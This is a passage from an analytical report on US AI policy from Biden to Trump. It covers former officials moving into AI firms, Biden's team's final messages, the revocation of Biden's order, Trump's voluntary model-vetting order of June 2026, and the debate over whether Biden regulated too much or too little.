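| Bruce Reed | Head of AI at Common Sense Media | Children, social media, and how willing the companies were |
| Jake Sullivan | Teaches at Harvard | China and the value of the American lead |
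| Gina Raimondo | Co-leads RAISE US, a job retraining nonprofit that has OpenAI and Anthropic as partners | Jobs and relations with the companies |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive of RAND | RAND's part in the order |
| Marc Andreessen | AI investor and presidential adviser | The meetings of May 2024 |

Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Bruce Reed* confirms Reed's job. His concern for children's safety long predates the job, which matters more for what he now says about AI companies.

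Sullivan told Axios in January 2025 that he wanted to work on AI in the private sector. He went to Harvard. Walter Isaacson, interviewing him on PBS, noted that he teaches a course there on geopolitics in the age of AI. An academic post gives him no obvious commercial reason to favor one AI company over another, though he still has an interest in his own reputation.

The Revolving Door Project makes the broadest criticism of these moves. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) had found 98 former senior officials in the AI industry by 3 August, and nine days later the count was above 100. The group's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) reports that OpenAI had hired 22, Anthropic 14 and Meta nine. It argues that companies use these people's knowledge and contacts to get lax regulation and government contracts, and that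 a future Democratic administration shouldn't give them senior jobs again. It names Chhabra among the Anthropic hires but doesn't mention Buchanan, Reed, Sullivan or Prabhakar.

The best reply is that only some of the officials who worked on AI policy joined the industry. Pirate Wires, a technology publication that mocks Biden's approach as endless caution, looked at 35 former AI policy staff members and found that most of the top people had gone to universities and think tanks. The Revolving Door Project's count covers the whole executive branch and uses a broad definition of the industry that includes chipmakers, defense firms, consultants and some investors. Many of the people counted had nothing to do with the commitments or the order. The Revolving Door Project also accepts that attacks on the civil service may have pushed out some officials who had hoped to stay.

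David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the same job moves to support Andreessen. In March 2026 he answered a video of Andreessen's claims with the word "True" and asked his followers to guess where Biden's AI staff had gone afterwards. He gave the answer as "Anthropic," in a post that drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative group. Some of them did join Anthropic, but OpenAI had hired more former Biden officials than Anthropic by that August. And where somebody went to work in 2025 can't show what officials said in a meeting in May 2024.

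Sacks thinks Biden's officials wanted heavy control that would help a favored company, while the Revolving Door Project thinks AI companies hire them to keep controls light. To show that the hope of a job affected policy in 2023, either would need to identify a decision in which an official overruled colleagues to help a future employer, and neither has done so.

Some former officials also have a political interest. *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (Axios, July 2026) describes the American Innovation Policy Forum, founded by Alex Roark, who worked at the Federal Communications Commission under Biden. Former senior Obama and Biden officials sit on its advisory council, and it aims to shape Democratic AI policy before the 2028 election. People who hope to write the next policy have a reason to present the last one as a good start, whether or not an AI company has ever paid them.

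## How have the accounts shaped the administration's reputation since the order was revoked?

The reputation of Biden's AI policy has depended less on his team's final messages about it than on what Trump did next. Between 13 and 17 January 2025, the week before Trump began to undo the policy, Biden discussed AI in two speeches, Sullivan warned about it at a press briefing and in a phone call to Axios, and Prabhakar talked about it at her final public event in office. Trump then revoked Biden's order. Sixteen months later, after a new model alarmed his own officials, he signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their models before release.

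### The last week in office

At the State Department on Monday 13 January, Biden asked Trump to carry on his work on AI and climate. In *Biden puts AI and climate at the top of the list* (2025), Khalid wrote that the choice was somewhat surprising because the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, among other things, had overshadowed both subjects during Biden's term. On AI, Biden talked mainly about winning. "We are the lead," he said. "We must stay in the lead." He didn't want the industry to move abroad, as chipmaking had.

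Two days later, in his farewell address, Biden said much more about AI's dangers. *President Biden Uses Farewell Address to Warn of Rising Oligarchy* quotes him warning that "unless safeguards are in place" AI could threaten people's rights, privacy and work, as well as the nation's defense. CBS News reported that he also warned of a "tech industrial complex", adapting President Eisenhower's 1961 phrase about the arms industry. But he also said that "America, not China, must lead the world" in developing AI, according to California Insider's *In Farewell Address, Biden Touts Achievements, Warns of Tech Industrial Complex*.

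Sullivan's message was more alarming. When a reporter asked him that Monday to name the greatest threat facing the next administration, he chose AI, saying China or Russia would be easy answers, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI poses greatest geopolitical threat to US* (2025). Later that week he told Axios that failure could put "extremely powerful and lethal weapons" in many more hands and cause massive job losses. He added that he was "not an AI doomer" and thought the country could seize AI's opportunities if it managed its risks.

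He also said the government would need "a new model of relationship" with AI companies because private firms now held so much power. Although he had just called AI the greatest threat to the country, he didn't know what the model should be. He said it might consist of guardrails and some government support, or of "something more ambitious", and that some of the smartest people he knew were working on it. Buchanan made a similar admission to Ezra Klein two months later.

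GW Today's *White House Adviser Arati Prabhakar Discusses AI, Climate Change and Promoting Health* (2025) reports that Prabhakar, speaking at George Washington University, described a dark future of biased lending and health care, constant surveillance and so much fraud that people stop trusting one another. She then listed protections the government had already put in place. Banks that use algorithms had to explain why they turned down a loan, health care providers had to check that diagnostic systems didn't discriminate, and the Federal Trade Commission had banned the use of AI to impersonate a business or agency.

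Biden asked his successor to stay ahead and keep safeguards, and Sullivan asked people to take a danger seriously. Prabhakar's message was the most modest and the easiest to check, because she pointed to particular rules. It has also had the least influence on how people discuss Biden's policy. Commentators have since argued mostly about frontier models and China, and rarely about loan applications.

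### What the revocation ended

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, which removed the basis for the reporting requirement. Three days later he ordered a review of what agencies had done under the order. Fortune (2025) noted that he described existing policies as "barriers to American AI innovation" without naming any.

The law firm Mintz (2025) called the revocation "to some degree a symbolic first move". That is a fair description of much of the order, because agencies had already written many of the reports and guidance documents that Biden wanted. It is less accurate for the reporting requirement, which was supposed to continue for years and matter more as models improved.

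| Biden's policy | What happened next | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reporting on large models | It lost its basis when Trump revoked the order. | Trump's June 2026 order relies on voluntary access instead. |
| Voluntary commitments | The revocation didn't cancel them, because they were the companies' own promises. | They still have no legal force. |
| National security memorandum | It stayed in force for more than 16 months. | Trump replaced it on 5 June 2026. |
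| AI Safety Institute | The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. | Its parent agency has a supporting role in the June 2026 order, behind the National Security Agency. |
| Chip controls | Trump kept many of them but allowed sales of Nvidia's H200. | They are weaker than when Biden left. |

In the summer of 2025, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that the Trump administration had "not discarded" the national security memorandum. That was true at the time, but Trump has since rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

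Sullivan, the Trump White House and the privacy group EPIC have described the old memorandum very differently. Sullivan described it to Labenz as telling agencies that they were "behind the curve" in adopting AI and had to move faster. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) criticizes it for having "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates" and made the armed forces depend on single suppliers. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* highlights its emphasis on human rights, civil liberties and privacy.

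These descriptions are compatible. A president can tell agencies to adopt AI quickly and also restrict what they do with it, and the restrictions that EPIC valued are probably much of what Trump's officials called mandates. Sullivan's own emphasis did change. He presented the memorandum in October 2024 as a strategy for using AI's power and managing its risks, but less than a year later he was describing it mainly as a demand for speed.

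Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's replacement memo as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, disagreed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, calling the memo "neither deregulation nor acceleration". He thinks it requires both speed and safeguards. Trump did tell agencies to test AI systems and make sure people could control them. He also offered to help companies protect their technology by sharing intelligence on threats, vetting staff and improving data center security. Biden's officials had made a similar offer in the document it replaced.

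Sullivan was most surprised that Trump loosened the chip controls. In January 2025 he had told Bloomberg that he wasn't worried about Trump doing so in deals with technology companies, according to The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Trump later let Nvidia sell China the H200, its second most powerful chip, with the government taking 25% of the revenue. Sullivan told The Verge in January 2026 that his team's 2022 exercise on an AI race with China had assumed the controls would continue. "Maybe that was a failure of imagination on my part," he said.

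His assumption had been reasonable, because the controls began as an extension of Trump's first-term policy and had bipartisan support. But it weakens the idea that Biden's team based its policy on the measures most likely to last.

### From rights to rivalry

In 2023 Biden's officials talked mostly about safe products, deepfakes, discrimination and the mistakes of social media. By 2025 and 2026 former officials were talking mostly about China, the approach of AGI and how slowly the government was adopting AI. Individual speakers changed less than this contrast suggests, so officials changing their minds may not fully explain it.

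Prabhakar's subjects hardly changed while she was in office. Her last speech, much like her 2024 interviews, was about discrimination, privacy and fraud. Reed has kept focusing on children and social media. Buchanan was explaining the order's safety tests to a Washington audience in June 2024, but by March 2025 he was telling Klein that AGI was coming. He had believed in the importance of compute since at least 2020, though, so his views probably changed less than the subjects he discussed.

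Much of the shift therefore comes from a change in who was talking. In 2023, Reed, Zients and Prabhakar gave most of the explanations, and they were explaining a domestic policy. Since then, two national security officials have given many of the best-known interviews. Sullivan alone discussed AI in at least five interviews or public events between summer 2025 and October 2026.

Sullivan's emphasis changed after the order was revoked. When The Verge's interviewer asked him about Trump rolling back "the entirety of Biden's AI executive order", he talked first about the chip controls and the H200. He also worried that Washington had abandoned work on safety, was driving away foreign talent and was cutting basic research. His argument about safety was also partly about China, which he said could end up "dominating the global conversation over standards" if the United States dropped the subject.

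He also defended safety for its own sake. He told The Verge that Trump's administration had "largely abandoned the safety agenda" and that history would judge this wrong. His criticism is easier to believe because he also gave the administration credit. He thought Trump's AI Action Plan had continued Biden's approach to the danger of AI helping people build biological weapons, and he praised an effort to work with allies on chips.

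His audiences account for some of the change. The Wire China's readers want to hear about China, and few interviewers would ask a former national security adviser about domestic issues such as mortgages. Biden's emphasis also depended on his audience. In his last speeches, given two days apart, he stressed America's lead to diplomats and the need for safeguards to the whole country, and he can't have changed his mind about AI in between.

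The technology also changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was much closer to the American ones than most people expected. Sullivan told Walter Isaacson in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* that the government had been following DeepSeek for "well more than a year" before that release. This makes his team look well informed, but it also means surprise at DeepSeek can't explain his growing emphasis on China. He told The Verge that the Chinese government had helped hype the release so that Western countries would give up on export controls.

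Politics probably explains more. The order was gone and few people in Washington still argued about it, whereas Trump was weakening the chip controls while Sullivan gave these interviews. Sullivan had led the chip policy and could still hope to save it, since many Republicans in Congress agreed with him. He told The Wire China that he had expected Trump to keep refining the controls. An argument about beating China, unlike one about algorithmic discrimination, could win over those Republicans.

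A less flattering possibility is that former officials are now being franker and have stopped stressing the reasons that suited a domestic audience in 2023. Axios reported that Biden's senior aides had been saying in private all along that every move was about China. This explanation fits Sullivan, whose 2022 speech was already about keeping a large lead, but not Reed or Prabhakar. They would have no obvious reason to keep talking about children and fraud if they had never cared about them.

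### Trump's order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that could apparently find security flaws in much of the world's software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting about it, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026). Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested that the government should vet new models "just like an FDA drug", which would require companies to get approval before release.

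Trump was due to sign an AI order on 21 May with technology executives in the Oval Office, but he canceled the event that day. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against the draft by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, who reportedly dismissed it as "just something doomers wanted". Trump signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June. The main changes cut the government's time with a model from 90 days to 30 and more clearly ruled out compulsory approval.

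Under the June order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a secret test of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to work with the government on that decision and to give it early access to those models. A separate body led by the Treasury coordinates efforts to find software flaws and distribute fixes, so that defenders can use the models' abilities before attackers do.

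| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Frontier models, civil rights, workers, privacy and the government's own use of AI | Cybersecurity, including frontier models and crimes committed with AI |
| Models covered | Any trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data, until officials set better conditions | Any above a threshold on a classified test of cyber abilities |
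| What developers do | Report their plans, security and test results | Give the government access to the model, for up to 30 days |
| Legal force | Compulsory, under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Power to block a release | None | None, and the text rules out licensing |
| Dangers in view | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
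| Lead agency for frontier models | Commerce Department | National Security Agency |

Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the June order but said the Trump administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". He is partly right, because both Biden and Trump wanted the government to learn about dangerous abilities before the public could use them. More than two years before Mythos, Biden's definition of a dangerous model already included models that automate powerful cyberattacks.

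Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement, which made companies answer questions, and his own order does not restore it. The closer precedents for his order are the AI Safety Institute's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which were voluntary and separate from the reporting requirement. The institute was renamed but continued, so "dismantled" is too strong a word for what happened to it.

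Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) rejects both the idea that Trump was quietly borrowing from Biden and the idea that he had reversed his own policy. It argues that the important novelty is the test, which is whether a model can find and exploit a software flaw. The article considers this a sound basis for a legal threshold if a government can measure it reliably, because the result is a clear yes or no, while experts disagree about how to measure whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

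Biden's compute threshold was a stopgap until officials had a better measure of danger. Trump's June order calls for such a measure, though only for cyberattacks. It is therefore narrower than Biden's order but more precise, and it gives officials something more useful than a questionnaire if the company agrees.

Just Security objects that companies can refuse to cooperate with a voluntary system, so it does nothing about a reckless developer or one that cooperates now and later changes its mind. The same objection applies to Biden's voluntary commitments and the 2024 testing agreements, but not to his reporting requirement.

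In practice, the difference in legal force soon became harder to see. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, later in June, the government used export controls against Anthropic and managed the launch of OpenAI's newest model. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that by August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and lawmakers were attacking its "ad-hoc" strategy. In October the administration still hadn't published its framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system.

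Biden's Commerce Department published its draft reporting rule and invited comments. Companies knew the numerical threshold and could work out whether they were above it, whereas outsiders don't know which models Trump's framework covers. Biden's order was stricter on paper, but companies may well have found it easier to deal with.

### The competing verdicts

The view that Biden's team laid foundations gained support in 2026. In Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026), Mike Masnick called Biden's approach "incredibly light touch" and accused Trump of rebuilding a worse version of what he had torn down. Masnick was writing in May, when officials were discussing a formal review of all new models, and the order Trump signed was milder. Constantin reports that executives at frontier AI companies then told Politico that Trump's improvised controls were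 more damaging than anything Biden had proposed.

The executives' view is useful evidence because their industry had given heavily to elect Trump. But they were unhappy with the current government and wanted clearer rules from it, and people in that position tend to remember the previous government kindly. They were also comparing Trump's controls in action with a Biden reporting rule that never took effect.

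Similar policies also don't show that one led to the other. Mythos would probably have pushed any administration toward early access, even if Biden hadn't tried something similar. Showing that Trump's officials built on Biden's work would require tracing what they inherited, such as testing methods, experienced staff or working relationships with the companies. The 2024 testing agreements are the most promising place to look.

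Warner and Masnick defended the officials' work but weren't speaking for them. Five months before Trump signed the June order, Sullivan predicted that history would condemn Trump's approach. Reed also spoke before the signing when he said that Mythos had shown Trump's administration the size of the security problem, so neither man was claiming that the order had proved him right.

The opposite view, that Biden regulated too much, became official policy in January 2025. Andreessen holds the most extreme version. Masnick quotes him as saying that Biden's approach "would impose tyranny far beyond anything even imagined" by the last century's Communists and Fascists. That claim is hard to take seriously, because he was describing a reporting requirement that would have applied to at most 15 companies.

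Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute is a better representative of this side because he has applied the same standard to both presidents. He attacked Biden's order in 2023. According to Lennett, he also called Trump's order a win for the "military-industrial complex" and for "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'", and warned that open-ended orders give officials new ways to control AI. What happened to Anthropic later that month supports his doubts about voluntarism.

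The same doubts could apply to Biden's voluntary commitments, since the companies that signed them knew the White House was preparing an executive order. But the Biden administration never forced a company to withdraw a model. Wang and colleagues also found that many signatories published little evidence that they had kept their promises, so if officials were quietly applying pressure, it wasn't very effective.

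Other critics of regulation were kinder to Trump. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told O'Brien that the June order was "a step in the right direction", but he feared that the National Security Agency's director could use the broad discretion it granted against companies in disputes with the government, such as Anthropic. A libertarian with that concern might prefer Biden's published threshold, which applied to every company.

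The third verdict is that Biden did too little. AI Now made that charge in 2025, and the argument over Trump's June order has given it new support. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". His criticism also applies to Biden's 2023 commitments, which were voluntary too. The reporting requirement would fare better by his standard because it was mandatory, but Trump was able to end it by signing one order.

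Biden's officials left no draft law for Warner or anyone else to introduce when Mythos made the danger obvious. Biden's defenders can answer that Congress wouldn't have passed anything stronger, which may be true but doesn't explain why there was no draft. When Congress finally had a reason to act, people were still working on Sullivan's "new model of relationship" between the government and the companies.
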